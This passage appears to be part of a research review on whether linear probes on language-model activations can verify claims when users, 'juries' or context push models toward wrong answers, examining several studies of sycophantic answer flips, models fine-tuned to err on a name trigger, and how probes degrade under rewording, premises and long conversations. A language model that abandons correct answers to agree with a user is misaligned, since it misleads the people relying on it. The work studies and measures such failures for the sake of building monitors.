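A direct test would put the opinion before the options and apply probes trained on neutral prompts to the same flips, at both the option tokens and the last token. It would also need to include some users whose opinions are correct. Many fact-checks contain a single claim rather than a set of options, and the natural place to apply a probe is then the end of the claim, where Marks and Tegmark trained theirs. None of these interventions tested that position, so researchers have to measure separately how much an opinion stated before the claim changes the probe's reading there.

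## Tests of fixed probes on prompts that carry pressure

The most direct way to test whether a verifier withstands a user's opinion is to apply a frozen probe to prompts that push the model towards a wrong answer. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) got encouraging results from an early test of this kind in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. Probes scored much lower in later tests under social pressure, though the researchers did not all train their probes to detect the same thing.

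### Models that err on cue

Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters on each of 12 datasets, which gave them 96 "quirky" models. A quirky model answers two-option questions correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and makes a systematic error when the prompt contains the name Bob. In the addition dataset, for example, the model judges whether a sum is right, and with Alice in the prompt it accepts 24 + 31 = 55. With Bob, it accepts only results whose first digit is one too high, such as 65.

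The probes learned from Alice's prompts alone, and the researchers then applied them unchanged to Bob's. They scored each probe by the share of a gap that it closed:

gap recovered = (AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts, and the floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to reproduce Bob's wrong answers. The best method, logistic regression on the activations of both possible answers, recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling. In a harder test, the probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method still recovered 75% of the gap, which is an AUROC of about 0.79 given an average floor of 0.53 and ceiling of 0.87.

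On Alice's prompts the correct answer is always the one the model gives, so truth and the model's answer are perfectly confounded, as in Jayabahu's game. Mallen and colleagues recognised that a probe trained on these prompts could learn to track either one. Probes in the middle layers mostly learned the truth, but what probes learned in later layers was less predictable. The team therefore proposed using the earliest layer whose AUROC on ordinary held-out data exceeds 0.5 by at least 95% as much as the best layer's does. This rule needs no examples of the model being wrong, so the designer of a verifier could apply it before knowing what kind of pressure to expect.

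*Split Personality Training* (2026) still cites this work as evidence that linear probes can recover correct answers when a model's output is wrong. The work is weaker evidence about user opinions, because fine-tuning taught these models a fixed rule for erring, and the name Bob only triggers that rule without suggesting a wrong answer or a reason to believe one. The average also combines very different results across datasets. In the harder test, the best method recovered 92% of the gap on text sentiment but only 40% on science questions from the SciQ dataset. On the datasets about capitals and authors, the floor and ceiling were so close that the measure meant little.

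Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that flags a prompt when its probe scores across all layers are unusual compared with those for Alice's easy questions. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95, without using any examples of Bob to set it up. But the detector was supposed to flag every prompt with Bob in it, so one that detected only the unfamiliar name would have scored just as well.

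### Four hundred questions that the model knows

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, tested frozen answer probes under pressure that contains a wrong answer. They selected 400 four-option exam questions on history, government and philosophy for which Llama-3.1-8B gave the correct letter a probability above 0.8 on the neutral prompt. The prompts end with "The correct answer is (", so the next token is a letter. For every layer, they trained a linear probe to predict the correct letter from the last token's activations on neutral prompts. They then applied the probes unchanged to prompts with twelve kinds of pressure.

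In the "direct user assertion" condition, the user gives the question and the options, says that anyone who picks the correct letter is definitely wrong, and claims to be extremely confident of another letter. Most of the other conditions use arguments from a "jury" of three other models, all for the same wrong option. These arguments are either persuasive or deliberately weak, and they appear in the user's message, in the assistant's own earlier turns or as the output of a tool. The table shows seven of the twelve conditions. "Yield" is the paper's measure of how often the model switches to the wrong answer.

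| Pressure | Yield | 100% minus yield | Accuracy of final-layer probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three feeble arguments, no claim of consensus | 10.25% | 89.75% | 88.5% |
| Named jury, feeble arguments | 30.25% | 69.75% | 53.0% |
| Direct user assertion | 44.0% | 56.0% | 35.5% |
| Direct user assertion, repeated at length | 45.5% | 54.5% | 39.8% |
| Named jury, persuasive arguments | 75.75% | 24.25% | 18.75% |
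| Jury in the assistant's turns, persuasive arguments | 97.75% | 2.25% | 1.5% |
| Jury as tool output, feeble arguments | 99.75% | 0.25% | 0.5% |

The model answered every question correctly before pressure was applied, so if yield is the flip rate, the third column is the accuracy of its stated verdicts under pressure. The probe is less accurate than those verdicts in eleven of the twelve conditions and more accurate by one question in the other. In four further variants, which have no closing line claiming that the jury agrees, the probe is ahead by two percentage points in two and behind in two. A fact-checker who used the probe's answers instead of the model's would usually have lost accuracy, and any gain would have been very small.

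Kumarappan and Mujoo, however, measure yield from activations at layer 25 of 32, not from the model's spoken answers. They compute an average activation for each letter on neutral prompts, then count a question as a yield if its activation under pressure is closer to the wrong letter's average than to the correct letter's. If the activation has moved to one of the other two letters, the question may not count as a yield, but the four-way probe still gets it wrong, so the comparison is somewhat biased against the probe.

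The layer at which the researchers measure yield also matters. Under direct user assertion, the logit lens shows the wrong letter overtaking the correct one only at about layer 27, which is after that layer, so more than 44% of the spoken answers may have switched to the wrong letter by the final layer. Either effect could explain why the probe lags 20 points behind under direct assertion but only a point or two in several jury conditions.

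The final-layer probe follows the model's answer. This is unsurprising, because the filter made the model's answer match the correct one in nearly every training example.

The published averages don't show how many flips the probe recovered. If the 44% are all real flips, the model flipped on 176 of the 400 questions and held its answer on the other 224. The probe was right on 142 questions, which could include anywhere from none of the flips to 81% of them. The true share is much more likely to be near zero than near 81%, but only a count on the flipped questions could settle it. Mallen and colleagues argued that a reading no more accurate than the model's output can still be useful if it errs on different questions. That is the right standard here, but it can't be tested with averages.

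Kumarappan and Mujoo also added a system prompt that told the model to be sceptical of other models' claims. Under the persuasive named jury, yield dropped from 75.75% to 10.75%, while the frozen probe's accuracy rose from 18.75% to 66.5%. The instruction contained no information about any of the questions, yet it changed the probe's classification on about half of them. The probe was still wrong on a third of the questions, far more than the share on which the model still yielded.

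Yield under direct assertion also varied by model and subject. It was 7.8% in Qwen2.5-7B, 51.4% in Gemma-2-9B and 65.5% in Mistral-7B. In Llama it was 34% on biology questions and 65.5% on science questions that require calculation. Kumarappan and Mujoo suggest that a model can check a user's claim against a stored fact more easily than against an answer it has to work out in several steps. If so, claims about sums and derived quantities will be harder to verify under pressure than claims about names and places.

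### Substitution or degradation

Pressure can make a frozen probe fail in two ways, which call for different remedies. It can degrade the model's representation of the answer, so that the probe's choices become random and its accuracy drifts towards 25%. It can also replace the answer with another one, which the probe then picks with high confidence, and accuracy can fall below 25%. Kumarappan and Mujoo call this second failure substitution. In their running example, a question about Kant whose correct answer is D, the jury argues for A and the final-layer probe gives A a probability of 81%.

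By this rule, the juries with persuasive arguments and a claim of consensus cause substitution, and a single user, at 35.5%, does not. But the rule depends heavily on how many answers flip. If a probe were always right when the model kept its answer and always picked the user's letter when the answer flipped, its accuracy would be 100% minus the flip rate. It would fall below 25% only if more than 75% of the answers flipped. All six conditions in which the probe scored below 25% had yields above 75%. A single user could therefore cause substitution on every question that flips and still leave the probe's average accuracy above chance.

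With a flip rate of 44%, that imaginary probe would score 56%. If the flips had only obscured the answer, the probe would be right on a quarter of them by chance and score 67%. The observed 35.5% is lower than both. Either more answers had flipped by the last layer than at layer 25, or the probe also failed on questions where the model resisted the user. In the second case, the opinion would harm the verifier even where it didn't harm the model, which would be a serious practical problem. Comparing the probe's accuracy with chance separately on the questions that flipped and those that held would show whether flips do more than obscure the answer and whether the probe fails when the model resists.

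### Whether an earlier layer would help

Since the last layer contains the finished answer, the obvious remedy is to probe an earlier layer, before the pressure takes effect. To find where that happens, Kumarappan and Mujoo patched the last token's activation from the neutral run into the run with the persuasive named jury, one layer at a time, and measured how much the probability of the correct letter rose. The jury had lowered this probability by 0.764 on average. Patches at layers 10 and 12 recovered none of it, a patch at layer 14 recovered 0.289, and one at layer 16 recovered 0.668. Patches from layer 18 onwards recovered about 97% of the loss.

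The late patches carry over a finished answer, so the informative part of the curve is where it begins to rise, at layer 14. This fits the finding that opinion heads bring the user's answer to the last token before layer 17. Nearly all of the effect came from attention. At layer 17, restoring only the attention output gained 0.547, while restoring only the MLP output gained nothing. Mistral-7B showed the effect in the same range of layers. These experiments used juries, but a smaller test with 50 calculation questions and a direct user assertion also found most of the effect between these layers.

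A probe below layer 14 would therefore escape most of the pressure, but the last token carries little information about the correct answer before the layers where pressure acts. Kumarappan and Mujoo don't report probe accuracy under pressure at earlier layers, but they do report it for neutral prompts without the closing words about the correct answer. On those prompts, the probes identified the correct letter on 33% of questions at layer 9, 41% at layer 14 and 80% at layer 19. Increasing the number of training questions from 400 to 2,000 raised accuracy at layer 19 to 88% but left it at 41% at layer 14.

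This differs from the quirky models, whose middle layers gave the best transfer. The question format may partly explain the difference. A model judging a single claim can represent it as true or false before preparing its reply, but a model answering a multiple-choice question can't represent which letter is correct until it has found the correct option in the list. If so, results from four-option questions underestimate how well probes would work for verifying single claims. Nobody has compared the two formats under the same pressure.

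Kumarappan and Mujoo also tried to reverse the pressure's effect on the model's activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. On 50 questions, they took the 100 features at layer 19 that the jury had changed most and reset them to their average values on neutral prompts. This lowered the probability of the jury's answer by 21.9 percentage points but raised the probability of the correct answer by only 3.5 points. Most of the rest went to the other two wrong options. Nearly all of the effect came from features that the jury had weakened, so they conclude that pressure suppresses ordinary reasoning instead of switching on a special mechanism for agreeing.

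The experiment can't establish that there was no correct answer left to uncover. Resetting features to their average values over many questions could remove the jury's influence without restoring the correct answer, because those averages contain no information about which letter is correct for a particular question.

Predicting whether a model will yield looks easier than recovering what it would have said without pressure. A detector trained on prompts from four jury conditions reached an AUROC of 0.854 at layer 8 and 0.925 at layer 13, before the logit lens shows any answer. Pooling the conditions probably explains part of this performance. Yield rates ranged from 76% to 98% across the four conditions, so a detector that recognised only the condition would reach about 0.75. A detector trained and tested on the named jury alone scored 0.692 at layer 10 and 0.821 at layer 13.

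### Models before assistant training

Many researchers blame sycophancy on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training that rewards a model for replies people prefer. Kumarappan and Mujoo compared the assistant versions of four models with their base versions, which are trained only to predict text. For each pair, they kept the questions that both versions answered confidently, then applied three kinds of jury pressure. The base version yielded at least as often as the assistant version in 10 of the 12 comparisons, and both exceptions came from Mistral. Under pressure from the named jury, both versions of Llama yielded about 76% of the time, while Gemma's base version yielded about 57% of the time and its assistant version about 15%.

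So the tendency to adopt an asserted answer exists before RLHF, and assistant training often reduces it. These comparisons tested only unanimous juries, and the conclusion may not extend to a lone user's claim because a base model is not specifically trained to please a user. They also measured only behaviour, and later training could change what a frozen probe can read without changing behaviour.

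### Factual probes on sycophantic replies

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, by Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, examines that second possibility. They trained probes on true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction and moral judgements. For most kinds, the user asks for a fact and the assistant replies with the statement. The probe reads activations averaged over the reply. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one kind of statement worked well on the others.

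In the test of the probes on sycophancy, the model first answered science and mathematics exam questions with no opinion in the prompt. It then answered the same questions with a prompt that included a short biography of an expert and the expert's preferred answer. Suppose the model originally chose A. In a sycophantic example, the expert prefers D and the model now says D. In the matching honest example, the same expert prefers A and the model says A. Because the model agrees with the expert both times, a probe can't distinguish the two examples by detecting agreement.

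The factual probes' AUROC on these replies was about 0.55, barely better than guessing. Llama abandoned its answer on only 8.5% of the questions, and did so more often when it had been unsure or wrong. Ying and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only questions that Llama had first answered correctly, and got similar results. In this version every sycophantic reply is false and every honest one is true, so a probe that detected whether a reply was true should have separated them.

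But the form of the replies changed between training and test, along with the expert's opinion. The training replies state whole facts, such as "Paris is the capital of France." The test replies all use the same sentence and differ only in the letter, so averaging over the tokens dilutes the one token that differs. Applying the same probes to correct and incorrect letters given in reply to neutral prompts would isolate the effect of the opinion.

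Results from the base models give some evidence that the format isn't the whole explanation. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of statement reached 0.74 on sycophantic replies in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 in the assistant versions. Ying and colleagues infer that assistant training moves the representation of sycophantic replies away from that of other falsehoods. The comparison isn't exact, because each version was tested on its own flips. In the two Qwen models they tested, the difference appears only with a stronger penalty on large probe weights.

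To explain why some probes transfer and others don't, they compare the probes' directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which treats all dimensions of the activations equally. They weight it by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data:

similarity(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / (√(w₁ᵀΣw₁) · √(w₂ᵀΣw₂))

The weighted measure gives little weight to dimensions along which the activations hardly vary, because they can't affect a classification. It accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. Researchers can use it to explain a failure afterward but not to predict one, because computing it for sycophancy requires a probe already trained on sycophantic replies.

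A second test in the same study is closer to fact-checking. Before each statement, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement breaks the pretence and is labelled a lie. Factual probes again scored about 0.55 on these reversed labels, which corresponds to about 0.45 for the plain truth of the statement. Such probes usually separate ordinary true and false claims like these easily, so one line of framing was enough to make a fixed probe nearly useless for telling whether a claim is true.

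Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all the datasets together, and it did about as well on each as the best specialised probe. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that narrower training fails to find it. For a verifier, this probe counts as refitted rather than fixed, because its training data included labelled sycophantic replies. The result shows that a linear probe can separate those replies from honest ones, but not that a probe trained only on plain facts would do so.

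It is also uncertain what the joint probe detects in the sycophantic replies. In those data, the reply differs from the model's own answer exactly when the expert contradicts that answer. A probe could therefore match the labels by detecting the contradiction instead of the reply's falsehood. An operator could still use that signal to decide which verdicts to recheck.

### From opinions to plain statements

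Pandey tested transfer in the opposite direction and obtained much higher scores. In each training prompt, a user gives an answer to a trivia question, starting with "I believe the answer to", and then asks "Am I correct?" Pandey labeled each prompt by whether the user's answer was wrong, regardless of the model's reply. He trained a logistic probe on activations at the last token of the prompt, about 85% of the way through the layers, using 100 wrong and 100 right opinions. He then tested it on 200 plain statements about other questions, which the model had to call true or false.

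The probe's AUROC was 0.83 for Gemma-2-2B, 0.84 for Mistral-7B and 0.85 for Qwen3-8B, but only 0.61 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. In the training data, users endorse every answer they mention, so "the claim is false" and "the user is wrong" are the same label. The probe still worked on test statements that have no user, which suggests that it had learned something about the claim. Pandey presents the probe as a research tool and says a deployed monitor would need an AUROC of roughly 0.9 with few false alarms.

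For the paper's main argument, Pandey ranked each model's attention heads by how much their output differs between right and wrong opinions, ranked them again using true and false statements, and compared the top of the two lists. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same. Across twelve models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the lists shared 40 to 87% of their top heads, while chance would give about one shared head. Silencing the 13 heads in Gemma raised its agreement with false opinions from 28% to 81% but left its accuracy on plain statements at about 70%. Pandey concludes that the model registers the user's error but agrees anyway, and that these heads make such agreement less likely.

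The evidence is clearest in Gemma. Qwen3-8B initially agreed with every false opinion, and silencing the shared heads lowered its agreement by 61 points. Its accuracy on plain statements was 50% before and after, the score a model would get by always answering "true", so the unchanged accuracy is not evidence that its knowledge was preserved. In two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, replacing the shared heads' outputs with averages did not clearly change agreement. Pandey attributes this to redundancy in one model and to a very low starting rate of agreement in the other. The claim that the heads carry a signal about falsehood thus has wide support, much more than the claim that they protect the model from the user.

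Pandey also tested whether the signal survives training against sycophancy with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model to favour one reply over another in each of many pairs. Agreement with false opinions fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. The probe's AUROC on plain statements barely changed, from 0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral and from 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma. A control run with shuffled preferences left both figures almost unchanged. Gemma's AUROC figures come from layer 14, where the signal was already weak before training, not from the later layer that gave 0.83.

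Ying and colleagues found that training a base model into an assistant separates sycophancy from other falsehoods, while Pandey found that a little more training of an existing assistant leaves the connection intact. These results do not necessarily conflict, because they concern different stages of training.

### What each probe had to read

In an appendix, Pandey offers an explanation for the gap between 0.83 and the scores of about 0.6 that Ying and colleagues reported for assistant models. Pandey argues that probes fitted to all of the activations pick up features peculiar to their training task, while directions computed from averages capture only what the tasks share. But another appendix describes the probe that scored 0.83 as a logistic regression on the full residual stream, the type that should fail according to this explanation. The explanation also relies on the near-zero cosine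 similarity between the probes' weights, and Ying and colleagues found ordinary cosine similarity to be a poor guide to transfer.

The labels and the direction of the tests differ so much that no such explanation is needed.

| | Label | Trained on | Applied to | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mallen and colleagues | The correct one of two answers | Prompts with Alice | Prompts with Bob | 89% of the AUROC gap |
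| Kumarappan and Mujoo | The correct one of four letters | Neutral questions | Questions with a user's wrong assertion | 35.5% accuracy |
| Ying and colleagues | Whether the assistant's statement is true | Plain statements | Replies that keep or abandon the model's own answer | AUROC about 0.55 |
| Pandey | Whether the user's answer is wrong | Questions with a user's opinion | Plain statements | AUROC 0.83 in Gemma-2-2B |

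All four results could hold in one model. When a model switches to a user's wrong answer on a trivia question, the last token as it begins its reply may encode that answer, so a frozen answer probe returns it. Some of the same token's activations may still mark the user's claim as false, and a probe trained to detect this would pick it up. The reply then reads like any other agreement, and a probe trained on plain facts finds nothing unusual in it.

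Llama-3.1-8B comes closest to showing this combination. Kumarappan and Mujoo's final-layer answer probe did badly on this model when a user asserted an answer. Pandey trained and tested a probe for wrong opinions at layer 19 of the same model, and its AUROC on held-out opinion prompts was 0.949. The two sets of prompts differ, since Pandey's users are polite and mention one answer without a list of options. Still, the information that a user is mistaken seems to be present at the last token slightly after the layers where the user's answer reaches that token.

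Knowing that the user is wrong doesn't identify the correct answer to a four-option question. It is enough for a fact verifier if the user asserts the claim being checked, because a claim that a mistaken user asserts is false. None of the users in Pandey's study deny a claim, so the probe hasn't been tested on users who wrongly deny a true one.

The score of 0.949 is also an average over all the opinion prompts, including those on which the model corrected the user. Pandey doesn't report it separately for the prompts on which the model gave in. The paper also doesn't describe any step that excludes questions the model can't answer without the opinion, so the model may sometimes have agreed out of ignorance rather than sycophancy. Finally, the probe's training data included labelled opinions. A probe used for verification would more often be trained on plain statements and then applied to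 opinions. Ying and colleagues found poor transfer in that direction, though with a different label and a different kind of reply.

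## How probes respond to changed wording, presupposition and conversation

A probe-based verifier has to cope with more than users' opinions. People misspell words, ask in another language, take a falsehood for granted while asking about something else, or return to a subject after a long conversation. Experiments on these changes also help to interpret the results on opinions. If random characters before a claim move a probe's reading as far as a user's false belief does, deference to the user can't fully explain the effect of that belief.

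### The same claim in altered wording

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements in ways meant to keep their meaning, then measured how well probes still separated the two. They added one to five typos, inserted stray punctuation every 25 characters down to every 5, rearranged sentences into Yoda's word order, and machine-translated them into French and Spanish. They also negated statements and reversed the labels to match. They used Azaria and Mitchell's true/false sentences and three sets of questions, pairing each question with one of its possible answers.

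The paper's thesis is that a model separates true from false only where a statement superficially resembles its training text, meaning that the spelling, phrasing and word order are of a familiar kind. Since few developers publish their training text, Haller and colleagues estimated familiarity from perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log P(token i | earlier tokens))

Here N is the number of tokens. If a model gives each token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. If typos lower those probabilities to 1/50, the perplexity rises to 50. For OLMo, whose training text is public, the researchers checked this estimate by counting how often six-token sequences from the statements occur in that text. Versions of the dataset with higher perplexity tended to have lower counts (a correlation of −0.69).

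On the unaltered true/false statements, linear probes, nonlinear probes and the model's own answers all had AUROCs of at least 0.96 for Llama-3.1-8B. The answers were scored by the probability the model gave to "correct" when asked about each statement. All three AUROCs fell as perplexity rose. Haller and colleagues summarise each decline as the slope of a line fitted to AUROC against perplexity, so a more negative slope means less robustness.

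| Model | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Spoken verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −0.98 | −1.53 | −0.37 |
| OLMo-2-13B | −0.69 | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.11 | −0.17 | −0.19 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.08 |

The probes were more stable than the model's stated verdict in the smaller Llama but less stable in the larger one.

The slopes are useful for comparing models, but they don't measure how many points of AUROC were lost. The paper describes them as standardised, but one reaches −5.30 on exam questions, and a slope standardised in the usual way can't go below −1. A larger model probably also assigns the altered text lower perplexity, and the same loss over a narrower range of perplexity gives a steeper slope. A flat slope can mean that a probe is robust or that it started near chance and had little to lose. The researchers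 left their smallest Llama model out of the comparison of sizes because its probe started near chance.

They trained a new probe on each altered version, so the declines don't come from applying an old probe to unfamiliar text. In principle this makes the result more serious, because the information itself has become harder for a probe to find. However, they chose the layer using unaltered statements and kept it for the altered ones, so some of the decline could be because a different layer had become the best one. A typo in a name can also remove the fact that the statement depends on.

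Familiarity doesn't fully explain the declines either. Translation hardly raised perplexity but lowered the probes' AUROC more than that rise would predict. On exam questions, AUROC fell most steeply in medicine and history. It fell only mildly in sociology, where the questions are about a tenth as long as those on world history. When Haller and colleagues kept only the questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly, AUROC was higher but the slope was about the same, at −0.67 compared with −0.53 for all questions. A correct answer to a neutral prompt, which studies of flips usually require, therefore doesn't guarantee that the probe's reading will survive rewording.

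### Frozen probes on negation and questions

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. In eight Llama models, they trained four simple types of probe on affirmative statements about a topic, then tested the frozen probes on the negated versions. The probes transferred on none of the six topics in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 models, four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in its instruction-tuned version. Bao and colleagues conclude that a consistent truth direction exists only in more capable models. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as transfer, which is a low bar.

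Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes failed on statements containing "not", and the two teams explain this differently. Haller and colleagues attribute the failure to the trained probe, since their refitted probes separated negated statements as well as affirmative ones. Bao and colleagues attribute it to the model, since the same simple probes succeed in stronger models. Both explanations can be right, because a weak model may separate true from false along one direction for affirmative statements and along another for negated ones. A probe fitted to one kind of statement would then fail on the other.

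Bao and colleagues also applied probes trained on plain statements in Llama-3.1-8B to exam and trivia questions, each joined to an answer. On the exam questions, these probes were better at ranking right answers above wrong ones than probes trained on exam questions, which suggests that short, clean statements give a better estimate of the truth direction. In one condition, the prompts began with five solved examples, and making three of them wrong had almost no effect on the probes. This is milder pressure than the dozens of wrong examples in the GPT-J experiment, and no one in the prompts makes a claim about the question being tested.

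In a practical trial, Llama answered each trivia question 20 times, and 55.3% of the answers were right. The probe scored 80.3% of the answers as true, and 64.1% of those were right. These figures imply that discarding the other answers removed about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones, which makes the probe a useful filter, though most wrong answers still passed.

### When a reading should move

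A typo should never change a verdict about a fact, but some other additions to a prompt should. Bayes' rule gives a way of telling them apart. For any text that comes with a claim,

odds that the claim is true, given the text = odds without the text × P(text | claim true) / P(text | claim false)

Text is evidence about a claim if people are more likely to write it when the claim is true than when it is false, or vice versa. Framing, in the strict sense, changes how the claim is presented but is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so any shift it causes in a probe's reading is an error.

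A user's opinion is usually some evidence about a claim. Suppose a user's opinions on obscure claims are right about 80% of the time, whether the claims are true or false. The user is then four times as likely to say "I believe this is true" about a true claim as about a false one (0.8/0.2 = 4). If a claim has even odds, that opinion should raise its probability from 50% to 80%. If the odds that Chicago is in Canada are 1 to 10,000, the same opinion raises them to 4 to 10,000, which is still only about 0.04%. So a flip on an elementary fact is an error even if users are generally well informed.

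Repeating a user's opinion five times or stating it more warmly adds no evidence. A presupposition is about as informative as an assertion, since someone who asks about "London, capital of France" seems to believe that London is the capital. A model that rejects the assertion but goes along with the presupposition isn't responding to a difference in evidence.

For some claims, the context supplies all the evidence. "The children are wet" can't be judged until the context identifies the children, and the prompt alone determines the value of Jayabahu's secret bit. A verifier that checks claims against retrieved documents needs probe readings that change with the documents. Context can also change what counts as true, as when the model has to continue a story. A probe reading may then be accurate about the story but useless to someone asking about the real world.

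Bao and colleagues trained probes on facts stored in the model and found that they also detected whether an answer or a summary agreed with a passage in the prompt. The researchers point out that following a false passage faithfully is acceptable in that task but not in fact-checking. A high score from such a probe could mean either that a claim is true or that the passage supports it, so a false claim could score high when the passage is wrong.

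### Premises, denials and random characters

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested whether probe readings change when they should. One prompt asks whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. It then gives premises, for example that New York is in the northern hemisphere, and ends with the claim that one of the two answers is correct. The researchers affirmed the premises, denied them, left them out, or replaced them with unrelated premises or random characters. They tested Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and two versions of OLMo-7B.

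The readings generally moved in the right direction. For a logistic probe on Llama-2-7B, trained without any premises, answers that the premises support had an average probability of 0.78 when the premises were affirmed and 0.59 when they were denied. Answers that the premises contradict averaged 0.24 and 0.41, respectively.

The probes' readings also shifted in response to irrelevant text, which should not have affected them. Schouten and colleagues divided this shift by the shift caused by the real premises. For the same probe, the ratio averaged 1.04 for random characters and 0.90 for unrelated premises, so random characters moved the reading about as far as relevant information did. Training on prompts that contained premises lowered the ratios to about 0.4 and 0.6 at the best layer. These averages give a lot of weight to claims on which the real premises had little effect, but the problem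 appeared with every probing method they tried.

When a user adds "I believe this is true", a frozen probe's reading may change because of the stated belief or because the prompt is a sentence longer. Studies of user opinions rarely control for the extra text. Comparing the opinion with filler text of the same length would separate the two effects.

The denied premises raise a further question. If the prompt states that New York is not in the northern hemisphere, a model can take this at face value and lower its support for December, or it can rely on its own knowledge and ignore the denial. Schouten and colleagues measured both tendencies. In the logistic probe's readings, Llama-2-7B was much closer to taking the prompt at face value. In its later layers, the instruction-tuned OLMo leaned further that way than the version without such training, which suggests that this training makes a model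 more inclined to represent earlier statements as true. (Kumarappan and Mujoo's comparisons of what models answer mostly point the other way, but they involved juries and other models.)

An intervention in Llama-2-13B showed that whether the model represents a premise as true affects the answers that follow. The researchers pushed the activations of affirmed premises towards "false" along the probe's direction in layers 8 to 14. This lowered the probability of answers the premises supported, by at most about ten percentage points, and raised the probability of answers they contradicted. If a model represents a user's false statement as true, this can therefore distort the probe's readings of later claims that depend on it, including claims the user has given no opinion on.

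Choosing another layer didn't help. Schouten and colleagues found no layer at which a probe beat chance but ignored the premises.

### The angle between truth vectors

Context can shift a model's representations of both true and false statements, or it can change the direction that separates them. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured the change in direction in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Some of their statements come from published fact-checks on politics and science, with the accompanying evidence as context. These are closer to what a verifier would check than exam questions are.

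They prompted the model to support each statement and, separately, to refute it. They took the activations at the last token before each reply and labelled them by whether the reply would be true. The truth vector at a given layer is the difference:

v = a_true − a_false

Comparing the vector with context, v_c, and the one without, v_n, gives two measures:

θ = arccos( v_c · v_n / (|v_c| |v_n|) )

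relative magnitude = |v_c|² / |v_n|²

In a two-dimensional example, suppose that without context the true activation is at (4, 1) and the false one is at (1, 1), so v_n = (3, 0). A probe trained on this pair and then frozen measures only horizontal position, and it scores the true activation 3 higher than the false one. The table gives four possible effects of adding context.

| Truth vector with context | Angle | Relative magnitude | True score minus false score, frozen probe |
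|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0) | 0° | 4.0 | 6 |
| (3, 4) | 53° | 2.8 | 3 |
| (0, 5) | 90° | 2.8 | 0 |
| (−3, 4) | 127° | 2.8 | −3 |

The frozen probe's difference is |v_c| cos θ. When θ is below 90°, the probe still ranks true above false. At 90° it scores them equally, and above 90° it ranks false above true. In the last three rows the two activations are equally far apart, so a refitted probe could separate them equally well. A large angle can therefore make a frozen probe fail even when no information has been lost.

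In all four models the angle was close to 90° in the early layers, as expected for unrelated directions, since random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. It then dropped sharply to a minimum at about layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, and at layers 20 to 25 in the two smaller models. In later layers it stayed level or rose again, and it never reached zero. Context usually lengthened the truth vector a little. In Llama's last layer, the relative magnitude for statements about disputed borders was 1.18. Because this measure is squared, the vector was about 9% longer.

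Context that contradicted what the model had learned produced larger angles than context that agreed with it. In three of the models, the angle for contradicting context grew again in the late layers. Adarsh and colleagues suggest that stored knowledge and context compete there. But the angle doesn't show whether a model was misled or corrected, because a false document and an accurate one that overturns a mistaken belief could rotate the vector by the same amount.

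A more serious problem is that the angle and magnitude don't depend on which statements are labelled true and which false. Swapping all the labels would reverse both v_c and v_n and leave the two measures the same. For each statement, the angle is the one between "told to support" and "told to refute", whichever of these is true. The researchers also kept only statements on which the model obeyed all four instructions, so the activations come from just before a reply that the prompt had dictated. Their result may therefore describe how context rotates the representation of the coming answer. They did train separate probes for truth on the activations, and these were often most accurate in the middle layers, so the activations do contain some information about truth.

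### Conversations that reverse the reading

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports larger changes. The researchers appended yes/no questions to a conversation, filled in each answer in turn, and read Gemma-3-27B's activations at the word "Yes" or "No". For each question, they subtracted the probe's score for the other answer from its score for the factual one, then summed these differences to get a margin. A negative margin means the probe tends to score falsehoods above facts.

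Lampinen and colleagues began with a control in which a user announces that it is "opposite day" and the conversation continues with two reversed answers, one of them that the Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica. Gemma's accuracy on general facts dropped from 99.0% to 11.8%, and the margin of a probe trained on plain questions became negative. As in Jayabahu's game, the probe might have been tracking the answer that the situation called for. They therefore retrained it on data that included opposite-day prompts labelled with the real facts, the same remedy as fitting on allies and rivals together.

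They then applied the new probe to two conversations. In one, taken from earlier research, a user talks to a chatbot about its consciousness. In the other, the chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Both conversations came from other sources, and the researchers replayed them to Gemma as if it had taken part.

| Questions | Conversation | Spoken accuracy before | Spoken accuracy after | Probe's reading after |
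|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | Consciousness | 99.0% | 95.0% | Roughly holds |
| General facts | Chakras | 99.0% | 95.0% | Roughly holds |
| The model's consciousness | Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Inverts |
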